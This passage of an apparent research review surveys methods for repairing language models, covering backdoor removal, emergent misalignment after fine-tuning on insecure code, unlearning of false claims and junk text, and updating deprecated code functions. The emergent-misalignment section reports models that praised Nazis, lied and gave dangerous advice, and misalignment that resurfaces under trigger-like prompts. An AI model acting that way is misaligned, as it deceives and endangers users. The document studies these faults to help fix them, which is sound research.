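The first term preserves performance on the ordinary task, the middle terms stop the trigger from affecting the output and the internal activity behind it, and the last keeps the weights near their starting values. The clean copy supplies the right answer as a definite target. The method still works by teaching the model a behaviour that counteracts the backdoor, and Chapagain and colleagues say it does not guarantee deletion.

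TICU does not solve the case of a completely unknown trigger. It relies on a detector that looks for small, tight clusters in the training data, and it reconstructs the trigger from the flagged examples. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how often the detector was right.

They ran 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and compared each repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained on clean data. TICU came closest to the retrained model in 30 of them. On film reviews with Llama-2, where the trigger was a rare sentence structure, TICU got 79.4% of triggered reviews right, compared with 66.9% for NPO and 79.0% for the retrained model. NPO looked better on the attacker's goal alone, because it called only 6% of negative reviews positive, compared with 20% for TICU. Most of NPO's errors must therefore have been positive reviews that it now called negative.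 TICU failed against the same trigger on news articles in Mistral-7B, where it got 46.8% right, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

Accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed between 90% and 95%. Chapagain and colleagues tested only classifiers. Unlike a classifier, a chatbot has no short list of labels to check to see where a backdoor went.

### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Implanted behaviour does not always need a trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

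*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, proposes that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens features representing malicious characters, which are among the many kinds of characters a model encounters in pre-training. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens these features because they make the bad answers more likely, and the model also adopts the characters' other behaviour. The researchers split the model's internal activity into separate features and found one, which they named "toxic persona", that distinguished every misaligned model from the aligned ones.

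On this account the repair should be easy, since good examples only have to bring back the model's usual character. The researchers took a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The model repaired with secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. The researchers suggest that data from the same field may reverse the original training, while data from another field mainly suppresses its spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also cites work that found quick ways to realign such models.

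Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a flaw in evidence of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice didn't corrupt it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could corrupt the model again. The safe data had apparently changed the model's behaviour partly through the form of its answers. They tested one model with eight questions, so their result gives reason to be cautious about quick cures but doesn't refute the GPT-4o experiment.

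*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to distrust quick repairs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests, but even after all 10,000 examples they could still be misaligned when the prompt resembled the original bad data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

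Mixing good data with the bad also left models misaligned mainly when the prompt resembled the bad data. With 20% insecure code in its training set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to almost none of the ordinary questions, but to 22% of them when the prompt imposed a code template. With the template, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 31%. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but 8.7% of its answers about a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not drop.

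In these experiments, training on good data turned an obvious fault into something close to a backdoor. No attacker chose the trigger, and the developers would not know what it was, but they could use the bad training data to guess which topics and formats to include in test prompts.

A developer who kept earlier copies of the model can also revert to one of them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps misbehaved on unrelated questions, but copies saved at step 8 had learned the task without misbehaving on those questions. The step 8 copies still write insecure code, though, because that was the task. To remove that fault as well, the developer would have to go back to the copy from before the fine-tuning and repeat the fine-tuning with corrected examples.

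## Removing false claims and low-quality text from language models

A false claim needs no trigger, so it reaches everyone who asks about the subject. Suppose a language model correctly gives Nelson Mandela's birthplace as Mvezo, a South African village, and then trains on passages that place his birth in the United States. After unlearning, the model might answer "Johannesburg" instead of "the United States", which is still wrong. Only "Mvezo" counts as restoration, but a test that just checks for the false claim would pass both answers.

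The result depends on what happened to the true answer. A model gives every possible answer *i* a score *z_i* and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose four possible answers have scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the false passages raise the last score to 7. The table shows two possible outcomes of a repair that returns this score to 0.

| Answer | Before the false passages | After them | Repaired, true answer intact | Repaired, true answer damaged |
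|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mvezo | 84% | 12% | 84% | 30% |
| Johannesburg | 11% | 2% | 11% | 49% |
| Cape Town | 4% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| United States | 1% | 86% | 1% | 2% |

In the first case, the score for Mvezo stayed at 5. The false answer had only scored higher, so removing it makes the true answer the highest-scoring one again, although nobody supplied it. In the second case, the false passages or the unlearning itself also lowered the score for Mvezo to 2.5, so removing the false answer leaves Johannesburg with the highest score.

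*CURaTE* (2026) counts refusals such as "I don't know" as success, because a model could otherwise pass by replacing one wrong answer with another. A refusal is safer than a wrong answer, but it withholds a correct answer that the model may still know.

### The RESTOR benchmark

Rezaei and colleagues built RESTOR to measure whether unlearning restores a model's true answers. They took 1,051 facts about 50 people from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced some with plausible false ones. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each with five false statements about one person. Real web pages mix falsehoods with other material, so in most versions the passages also contained true statements about unrelated things, such as who designed the Sydney Opera House.

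Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on these passages, then used the passages as the forget set for each unlearning method and a sample of ordinary web text as the retain set. No method trained on the true facts, although they used 100 of those facts to choose the methods' settings. To test a model, they drew three answers to each question and had GPT-3.5 judge whether most of them were acceptable.

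The clean model answered 65.84% of the questions correctly. In the table, "KL" is the paper's own method, which pushes the model away from the corrupted one.

| True statements mixed into each passage | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% |
| 5 | 50.71% | 42.17% | 45.16% | 64.92% |
| 10 | 49.35% | 32.73% | 41.80% | 62.80% |
| 15 | 50.36% | 34.85% | 47.52% | 63.95% |
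| 20 | 45.72% | 35.29% | 41.95% | 63.41% |
| 25 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% |

The false statements did little harm by themselves but much more when combined with true ones. Rezaei and colleagues think the longer, more varied passages made the training more effective. Such passages are also harder to filter out because they read more like normal text. Average perplexity fell from 30.0 for passages without true statements to 15.8 for those with 25.

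For the version with 20 true statements, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the facts that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong. The last column instead covers the facts that the corrupted model still got right.

| Method | Restored the true answer | Gave a new wrong answer | Kept the false answer | Lost answers that had survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.40% | 20.21% | 6.38% | 3.65% |
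| KL | 39.23% | 49.72% | 11.05% | 26.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28% | 66.31% | 12.41% | 32.12% |

Gradient ascent removed most of the false answers but left the model worse than before the repair. For example, the corrupted model still correctly gave Mandela's birthplace as Mvezo, but after gradient ascent its answer was Johannesburg. Corruption had changed the model's answer for the birthplace of the American politician Aaron Burr from Newark to New York City, and negative preference optimization (NPO) restored the correct answer.

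NPO's overall accuracy overstates how much it restored. The repaired model scored within 2.5 points of the clean model, even though more than a quarter of the lost facts stayed lost. The scores were this close because the repaired model correctly answered some questions that the clean model had got wrong, which must make up at least 4.5% of all the questions.

When Rezaei and colleagues gave the methods passages containing only the false statements, KL improved from 41.95% to 57.67% and gradient ascent from 35.29% to 47.51%, while NPO fell slightly to 60.48%. A developer who wants to use KL or gradient ascent should first cut the documents down to the false sentences.

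Restoration also depended on how accurately the clean model had answered questions about that kind of fact. Correct answers about citizenship and spoken language mostly came back, while those about causes of death and awards mostly did not. A model can often infer citizenship and language from a person's name and other information it has about them, so some of the "restored" answers may have been inferred this way.

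The ranking of the methods was more consistent than the size of the gaps between them. In another version, GPT-4 wrote a coherent article about other subjects and then inserted the false statements into it. This time gradient ascent helped, raising accuracy from 39.8% to 53.3%, and NPO raised it to 62.1%. NPO worked less well on Mistral 7B, where corruption cut accuracy from 51.95% to 35.03% and NPO brought it back to only 42.47%.

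### When the true answers did not come back

Rezaei and colleagues also damaged the model's knowledge without writing any specific false facts. They took 3,107 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia, and replaced common names with those of five target people. In one altered passage, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau takes a break from music and releases a fifth studio album. The model's accuracy on the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. After unlearning, accuracy was 32.41% with gradient ascent, 28.39% with KL and 31.17% with NPO.

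It is unclear why every method failed. One likely reason is that the passages contained no wrong answer for the methods to make less likely. For example, a sentence about Cousteau's album doesn't mention his birthplace, so making that sentence less likely doesn't make the right birthplace more likely.

Even the successes came under favourable conditions. The model went through the false passages only five times, and unlearning followed directly. Both steps changed the same small set of added weights, the LoRA adapters, while Llama's original weights stayed frozen. Everything the clean model had learned about Mandela was still there, so the repair only had to cancel a small, recent change. Rezaei and colleagues chose this design to test whether a method can return a model to an earlier state at all, which they regard as a precondition for success on harder cases.

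A developer who had trained false claims into adapters wouldn't need unlearning, because removing the adapters would restore the clean model exactly. False claims from pre-training can't be removed this way, because the model learned them along with everything else, in all its weights, and it may never have favoured the true answer. RESTOR offers a hint that unlearning recovers less when the damage is deeper. NPO brought the model to 61.99% accuracy when it had been trained on the false passages for three passes, and to 58.86% when it had been trained for ten.

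*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) is less favourable to NPO. It compares methods at equal levels of forgetting, using the KL divergence between their predictions and those of a reference model. Gradient ascent and NPO had divergences of about 5 to 7, even after a search through 32 combinations of settings, while methods that used a copy of the model from before the unwanted training came closer, at about 2 to 4. One of these trains the model to match the old copy on the forget set and its own current predictions elsewhere. Reverting fully to the old copy also erased the useful things the model had learned since.

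The two results are compatible because RESTOR counts right answers, and a model can give the right answer while its probabilities for everything else are distorted.

### A right answer that the model can't use

Someone who knows the correct information can train the model on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how well this works. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then asked about the capitals directly and through a guessing game.

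The game has eight city cards. A program prompts the model with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. One wrong answer doesn't change the result. The program always follows the same rule, so a change in the card it picks must come from the model's answers.

After 2,048 training steps on the true statements, the poisoned models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they found it only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction found it 88.4% of the time.

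The false capitals had not remained hidden in the models, since the program chose them on only 25 of 825 boards. The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others.

This result came from three runs of a single model, and the kind of poisoning made a large difference. In those runs, the false statements replaced the true ones and gave each target country the capital of another target country. When Tian and Rizoiu put the false statements beside the true ones, as would usually happen on the web, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. In two other model families, the correction also damaged clean models, so the extra training itself caused some of the harm there.

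False answers do not necessarily fade on their own. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of prompts that the model answered with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

RESTOR uses only direct questions, so it can't show whether a model can use the facts that NPO restored. A forgotten claim may also return by inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. False claims can support each other in the same way. A model that has unlearned the false claim that Mandela was born in the United States might still infer it from another false claim, that his mother spent her whole life in Chicago.

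### False stories

Many false claims are stories with no single wrong fact at their centre. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, 24 of whom were charged over deliberately lit fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on such posts and then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. It reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, and the others gave figures such as 13 or 133. A developer who checked a repaired model by searching its answers for "183" would therefore miss more than half of the answers that report arson arrests. In another experiment, the model learned the false story from passages that said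 "arrests for arson", even when they gave the correct number, 24.

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to unlearn two whole stories that fact-checkers have documented. One is that NATO's expansion forced Russia into its war against Ukraine, and the other is that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. Their forget set consisted of answers in which the model itself had told these stories, and they supplied no better explanations to replace them.

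They saved a copy of the model every ten training steps. Early copies still told the story, and late ones often produced broken or empty text, so they looked for the best copy in between. If *s* is the share of the original retellings that disappeared and *g* the share of broken answers, they ranked the copies by

$$s\,(1-g)^2$$

A copy that removes three quarters of the retellings and breaks a tenth of the answers scores 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61.

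Across four models with about 12 billion weights each, the selected copies produced the NATO story 74% less often and the Taiwan story 77% less often when answering direct questions. Most of the reduction held for differently worded prompts. For prompts that called for a comparison of explanations, the reductions were 70% and 58%. These figures come from an automatic classifier that agreed only moderately with human labels.

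One repaired model, asked why NATO's expansion had forced Russia into the conflict, replied that Ukraine "wasn't joining, nor planned to". Nobody had taught it this answer. Makovska and Fletcher suggest that the model already contained the alternative explanation and that the more dominant story had hidden it, much as "the United States" hid "Mvezo". They describe the overall result as a shift in how the model explains events, not as proof that the dominant story is gone.

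Unlearning also badly damaged some of the selected copies. One unlearned model, Lapa, lost only two points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its perplexity on the reference answers in the retain set rose from about 1.4 to 153. These were its own earlier answers to unrelated questions, and it now assigned them extremely low probability.

### Rumours in pictures

*OFFSIDE* (2025) extends the problem to models that read images as well as text, using transfer rumours about 80 football players. Each player has eight images. One shows a false transfer and belongs to the forget set, and three show real stages of the player's career and make up the retain set. Another three are altered versions of the retain images, used to test whether the model's knowledge generalizes, and the last carries the corrected news. Each image has fourteen questions, six about details specific to it,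 such as the transfer fee, and eight about permanent facts, such as the player's height.

The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the forget and retain sets and applied five unlearning methods. In a step they call relearning, they then trained each repaired model on the corrected news and asked about the forget set again. The table gives the factual score of the models' answers, where lower is better on the forget set and higher is better on the other two.

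| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Altered images | Forget set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.66 | – |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 9.86 | 9.83 | 5.79 | 8.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.97 | 5.34 | 3.86 | 8.49 |
| Gradient difference | 6.56 | 8.47 | 5.05 | 7.87 |
| KL minimization | 0.57 | 9.20 | 5.36 | 4.55 |
| Preference optimization | 1.59 | 9.65 | 5.67 | 8.23 |
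| NPO | 8.41 | 8.81 | 5.42 | 7.95 |

KL minimization is *TOFU*'s version of KL, and preference optimization trains the model towards substitute answers such as "I don't know". Their scores in the first column look excellent but are too low, since a model that had never seen the rumours scored 3.67. Both methods also failed on multiple-choice questions that listed the rumour as an option. KL minimization left accuracy there at 65.0%, compared with 64.4% for the unrepaired model. On a smaller version of the same model, KL minimization lowered the forget-set score only from 7.51 to 5.62.

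After relearning, every method except KL minimization ended up close to the model that had not undergone unlearning. *OFFSIDE* concludes that all of the methods hid the rumours rather than removing them. Compressing an unlearned model can similarly expose hidden knowledge.

Their scores don't quite prove this. Eight of the 14 questions about each forget-set image concern facts such as height, which the models learn again from the corrected news, so some of the rebound is legitimate learning. To find out how much, the researchers would have to give the corrected news to a model that had never seen the rumours. It is clearer that unlearning first didn't help the models learn the corrected news, since they all scored about 9.2 on it.

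A narrower task was to remove the false transfer details while keeping the permanent facts about the same player. Preference optimization did this best on the smaller model. It lowered the score for the transfer details from 6.40 to 2.85, while the score for the permanent facts fell from 8.74 to 7.97.

No method removed a rumour that was visible in the image itself. A plausible explanation is that the model read the false claim from the picture each time, so changing its weights was of little use. The same applies to a chatbot that repeats a page it has just looked up. The evidence is limited because each player had only one question of this kind.

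### Low-quality posts

Text can make a model worse without containing anything false. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* with posts from Twitter (now X). Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. The researchers continued pre-training four models on 1.22 million tokens of junk posts, control posts or a mixture of both, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 sample instructions.

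One test used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a prompt to reason step by step. Llama-3 8B scored 72.1% after training on control posts only, 71.2% with 20% junk, 69.3% with 50%, 64.1% with 80% and 57.2% with 100%. In most of the wrong answers, the model skipped the reasoning and went straight to a conclusion.

The other models suffered less. On the same test, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 88.0% after control posts to 83.5% after junk.

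Part of the damage came from the additional training rather than the junk text. The table compares Llama-3 8B after training on equal amounts of different text. RULER tests whether a model can find information in a long text. AdvBench measures how readily it complies with harmful requests, so a lower AdvBench score is better.

| Additional training text | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
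|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary web text alone lowered ARC-Challenge scores by more than ten points, about half of the total loss. The effect of the junk text is clearer on RULER, where ordinary web text did almost no harm.

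Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model that had trained only on junk. They first asked it to criticize and revise its own answers, without changing its weights, which made the results worse. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning about as often as it had originally, but by then GPT-4o-mini was supplying some of the reasoning.

Next they trained the model further on sample instructions, raising the number from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text or up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts. The instructions helped more than either kind of clean text.

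Even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points short of the undamaged model on ARC-Challenge, 9 points short on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. Given the scores in the table, these gaps mean that the best repair recovered only about 3 of the 20 points lost on ARC-Challenge, but 14 of 23 on RULER and 10 of 27 on AdvBench. Xing and colleagues infer that the damage is deep. But they deliberately used general-purpose data, and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning might have recovered more on ARC-Challenge.

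All of these repairs added training or changed the prompt. Xing and colleagues did not try to unlearn the junk, and there seems to be no published test of this. It would be hard with methods that train the model against the forget set, because a short popular post is mostly ordinary English and contains no wrong answer to suppress. The SQuAD passages in RESTOR were similarly difficult, and no method helped there. Subtraction might work better, since it needs only a second copy of the model trained on still more junk.

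In this experiment, the model trained on the junk during a short additional run, so a developer who had kept an earlier copy of the model could repeat the run from that copy without the junk. The posts to leave out would be easy to find because their length and popularity are on record.

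## Removing outdated facts and code

Restoring a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the bad data can undo many kinds of damage, but it doesn't help with outdated facts, because the earlier copy is outdated too. Retraining without the old statements doesn't help either if the fact changed after the training cutoff, because the remaining data lacks the new answer.

Correct answers about code can quickly become outdated. PyTorch, a library of ready-made functions for building neural networks, once solved least-squares problems with a function called `torch.gels`. In August 2019 its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels`, meaning they advised programmers to stop using it, and recommended `torch.lstsq` instead. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` too, in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A developer who updated a model in 2020 to recommend `torch.lstsq` would have had to update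 it again a year later.

The old answer is also still correct in some cases. A project that runs on a 2020 version of PyTorch needs `torch.lstsq`, because the newer function doesn't exist there. Someone who asks who was US president in 2022 needs the old name. Ideally, the repaired model would choose between the old and new answers by date or version instead of losing the old one.

### How often models write outdated code

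Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They cut off real programs just before a call to one of these functions and had seven models write the next line. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used the old functions at a rate of 37.4%.

GPT-3.5 used either the old or the new function in only 13.2% of 28,125 completions, and 37.4% of those contained the old one. Outdated functions therefore appeared in about 5% of all its completions. Later papers often misquote the 37.4% as the share of outdated calls among all the calls GPT-3.5 wrote. For the other six models, the equivalent figure was between 24.9% and 34.4%.

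GPT-3.5's choice of function depended heavily on the surrounding code. It chose the old function 85.7% of the time when the original author had used it, and 17.8% of the time when the author had used the new one. The rate also varied by library, and was about 50% to 70% for PyTorch. PyTorch had renamed many functions without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gave little hint of which name was current.

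### How model editing works

Many model-editing methods first locate a stored association in the weights and then overwrite it. ROME, a well-known example, looks for the layer that matters most for recalling a fact by scrambling the model's input, restoring the activity of one part of the network at a time, and checking which part brings back the right answer.

The method then treats a block in that layer as a lookup table. The block multiplies an input vector **k**, the key, by a weight matrix *W*. The key might represent "the president of the United States", and the resulting vector helps to produce the name. ROME calculates a new result **v**\* that would produce the new name, and changes *W* as little as possible to obtain it. In simplified form,

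$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}^{*} - W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{k}^{\top}}{\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{k}}$$

Multiplying this new matrix by **k** gives **v**\*. For a different key **k′**, the output shifts by the same change multiplied by (**k** · **k′**)/(**k** · **k**). The output for a key at right angles to **k** is unaffected, but if this ratio is 0.3 for the vice president's key, its output shifts by 30% of the change. The full method reduces these side effects by adjusting for how keys vary in ordinary text. MEMIT, its successor, spreads edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the changes to directions that other stored knowledge doesn't use.

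Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on outdated functions in three small code models. The four methods that locate and overwrite an association all produced the new function less than 10% of the time, even on the prompts used to make the edits. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because a fact about a president has a clear subject to serve as the key, while the code before a function call can be almost anything.

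AdaLoRA, which fine-tunes small adapters and gives the more important layers a larger share of the changes, worked better. It produced the new function on at least 98% of the edited prompts, but only about half of the model's calls on unrelated code stayed the same. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how much each layer matters to each function by averaging squared gradients, a method selective synaptic dampening applies to single weights. Their version, AdaLoRA-L, leaves alone the layers that matter to all functions and edits those that matter mainly to the target. It preserved 80% to 88% of the unrelated calls and took about four seconds per edit. On different programs that needed the same function, the edited model wrote the new one 74% to 84% of the time.

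### Removing the old function without choosing a new one

Editing raises the probability of a chosen new answer, whereas unlearning lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying what replaces it. Editing suits questions with one right answer, such as who is president. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that code is different because there are often several good ways to write the next line.

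In one example, the model completes a program that checks whether an object has reached its goal. Of five completions by the original model, one used the old function `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three compared the positions in other ways. After AdaLoRA-L, all five used the replacement. After gradient difference, none used the old function, two used the replacement, and the other three used other methods.

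To test unlearning on a larger scale, Liu and colleagues started from the same 145 pairs and collected 65,596 real functions that call the new version. They cut each function off before the call and had three code models, with 1.3 to 3 billion weights, each complete it five times. They kept a prompt for a model only if at least one of its five completions used the old function. This gave 7,746 prompts for the three models' forget sets and 7,660 for testing, covering at most 81 of the pairs for any one model. An earlier benchmark, in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025), also covered deprecated functions but didn't check that each model made the error.

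They compared eight methods, most of which also appear in tests on false claims. PROD, from the earlier benchmark's paper, removes the old function's most likely token from the model's predictions and trains the model towards the remaining ones. AdaLoRA-L was an editing baseline. The table shows results on the test prompts, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Wrote the old function | Wrote the new function | Other functions kept | Unrelated calls unchanged | Programming problems solved |
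|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.8% | 17.1% | – | – | 47.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 5.8% | 12.3% | 27.6% | 65.1% | 42.9% |
| Gradient difference | 3.7% | 23.5% | 34.1% | 85.6% | 46.8% |
| KL, as in *TOFU* | 8.5% | 17.9% | 32.8% | 75.8% | 45.9% |
| Random labels | 0.3% | 0.3% | 23.3% | 48.5% | 6.3% |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 11.0% | 23.2% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 23.8% | 35.9% | 93.1% | 48.2% |
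| SimNPO | 3.7% | 7.8% | 25.5% | 61.3% | 38.8% |
| PROD | 8.6% | 11.4% | 32.6% | 71.3% | 41.7% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.5% | 66.4% | 4.9% | 47.6% | 3.9% |

"Other functions kept" is the share of functions in the original five completions, excluding the old function and its replacement, that appeared again after the repair. Even an unchanged model would score below 100%, because five new completions would contain different functions. Liu and colleagues don't report a score for an unchanged model, so the column is useful only for comparing methods. The last column uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, so a one-point difference is less than two problems.

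Gradient difference removed nearly as many old calls as the most aggressive methods and did little damage elsewhere. The choice of retain data probably explains much of this. For each forget-set prompt, Liu and colleagues took the model's own completion with its most frequent function other than the old one, and trained the model toward that completion while training it away from the old function. The model therefore learned an acceptable substitute on the same prompts where the old answer was losing probability. Most tests of gradient difference use unrelated text as retain data, so a developer shouldn't expect the same result from the method in general.

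The KL method used the same retain data but left more than twice as many old calls. It trains the model to keep its original predictions on the retain completions. Those predictions still gave the old function name a large probability at the point where the name begins, so the retain term probably worked against the forgetting. NPO left the most old calls, which is expected because its loss weakens as the old text becomes less likely.

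After gradient difference, about 73% of the completions contained neither the old nor the new function, up from 52%. Liu and colleagues checked function names but did not run the completed programs, so it is unknown how many of these completions work. They also counted every use of an old function as a fault, so their results can't show whether the repaired models would still write `torch.norm` for a project that needs it.

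The benefit also varied by library. On SciPy, a library for scientific computing, gradient difference left old functions in 14% to 21% of completions, compared with 0.5% to 2.4% on TensorFlow. The models had rarely used SciPy's new functions before the repair, and they used them hardly more afterward. Gradient difference took an average of 8.3 hours on one GPU, about twice as long as gradient ascent.

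### Functions that changed after the training cutoff

Liu and colleagues also compared functions that maintainers deprecated before a model's training cutoff with functions deprecated afterwards. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still wrote 3.5% of the earlier group and 16.0% of the later group. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 1.7% and 12.2%. StarCoder2 wrote the replacement in 15.4% of completions for the earlier group but only 2.3% for the later one.

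Their explanation is that the training data contained only evidence that the later group was correct, whereas for the earlier group it could include warnings, programs that had already switched and examples of the replacement. Lowering the old function's probability therefore made the replacement more likely for the earlier group, but for the later group the model may have learned little about a replacement. However, the later group contained only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so peculiarities of a few functions could account for part of the gap.

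Editing should be less sensitive to the cutoff because it supplies the new answer. When Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder on the edited prompts, AdaLoRA-L worked about equally well for functions that had changed before and after the cutoff. On different programs, it did slightly worse with those that had changed after the cutoff, but that comparison covered only 38 examples of six functions.

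### Forgetting first, then learning

A developer can also combine removing old facts with adding new ones. In *Forgetting before Learning*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning on new facts can fail because the old ones conflict with them. Their method weakens the old knowledge by subtracting from the model's weights, then fine-tunes on the new facts. On two public datasets, this updated facts better than direct fine-tuning and beat other methods in most comparisons. Subtracting the weights of a small adapter worked about as well as subtracting changes to the full model, and sometimes much better.

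Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, do both at once. Their method, CURE, adds a second term to an ordinary unlearning loss. If *a*_new and *a*_old are the average log-probabilities per token of the new and the old completion, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}\right)$$

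The second term falls as the new completion becomes more likely relative to the old one. Tran and colleagues produced most of the new completions by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite outdated code. The table shows StarCoder2's outputs for the forget-set prompts.

| Model | Old function | New function | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| PROD alone | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
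| CURE with PROD | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

Most of the calls that PROD suppressed were replaced by something other than the recommended function. Tran and colleagues count these replacements as failures, whereas Liu and colleagues regard them as possible alternatives. Only running the programs could show which view is right. CURE did slightly better than PROD alone on HumanEval, but StarCoder2 still solved fewer problems after the repair (15.2%) than before it (18.0%).

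A less visible drawback of CURE is that the repaired model may write calls that fail on older library versions. Most of CURE's forget set comes from programs that used the old function, and some of those programs presumably run on versions that lack the new one. Without the repair, the model would usually match the surrounding code and call the old function. A developer could add examples that state an old version and keep the old function, to teach the model when to use each one.

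### Updating many facts at once

In Liu and colleagues' table, the models edited with AdaLoRA-L wrote the new function in two thirds of completions but solved almost no programming problems, and DeepSeek-Coder solved none. In Lin and colleagues' own test, the same method barely changed HumanEval scores, with the largest model going from 46.9% to 46.3%. The number of edits probably explains the difference. Lin and colleagues measured edits individually, while Liu and colleagues put thousands into one model. Each edit slightly disturbs whatever overlaps with it, and these disturbances add up.

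In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how scale affects replacing facts in economics, physics, history and biology. They gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, between one and 10,000 training examples. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. They set up ReLearn to redirect the model to the new fact instead of only erasing the old one, so the study compares two ways of replacing a fact.

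Editing changed the target facts more strongly than unlearning did, but it also did more damage to related knowledge. Luo and colleagues sorted the errors in open-ended answers and found unwanted changes to related knowledge in 35% of cases for editing and 15% for unlearning. The outdated fact survived in 20% of cases for editing and 35% for unlearning. Facts about history were the hardest to update with either method.

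Beyond a certain number of examples, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell, and the model still gave the old answer to the same question asked in reverse. A model might answer that Lyon is now the capital of France and still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital. Unlearning 1,000 examples took about 0.2 hours, compared with about six hours for editing on the same type of GPU.

Some gains were small. With ten examples on Llama-3-8B, editing reached 25% accuracy on the updated facts, while unlearning and plain adapter fine-tuning both reached 16.7%. The questions had four options, so random guessing would also score 25%. Scores well below that suggest the model still tended to choose the old answer.

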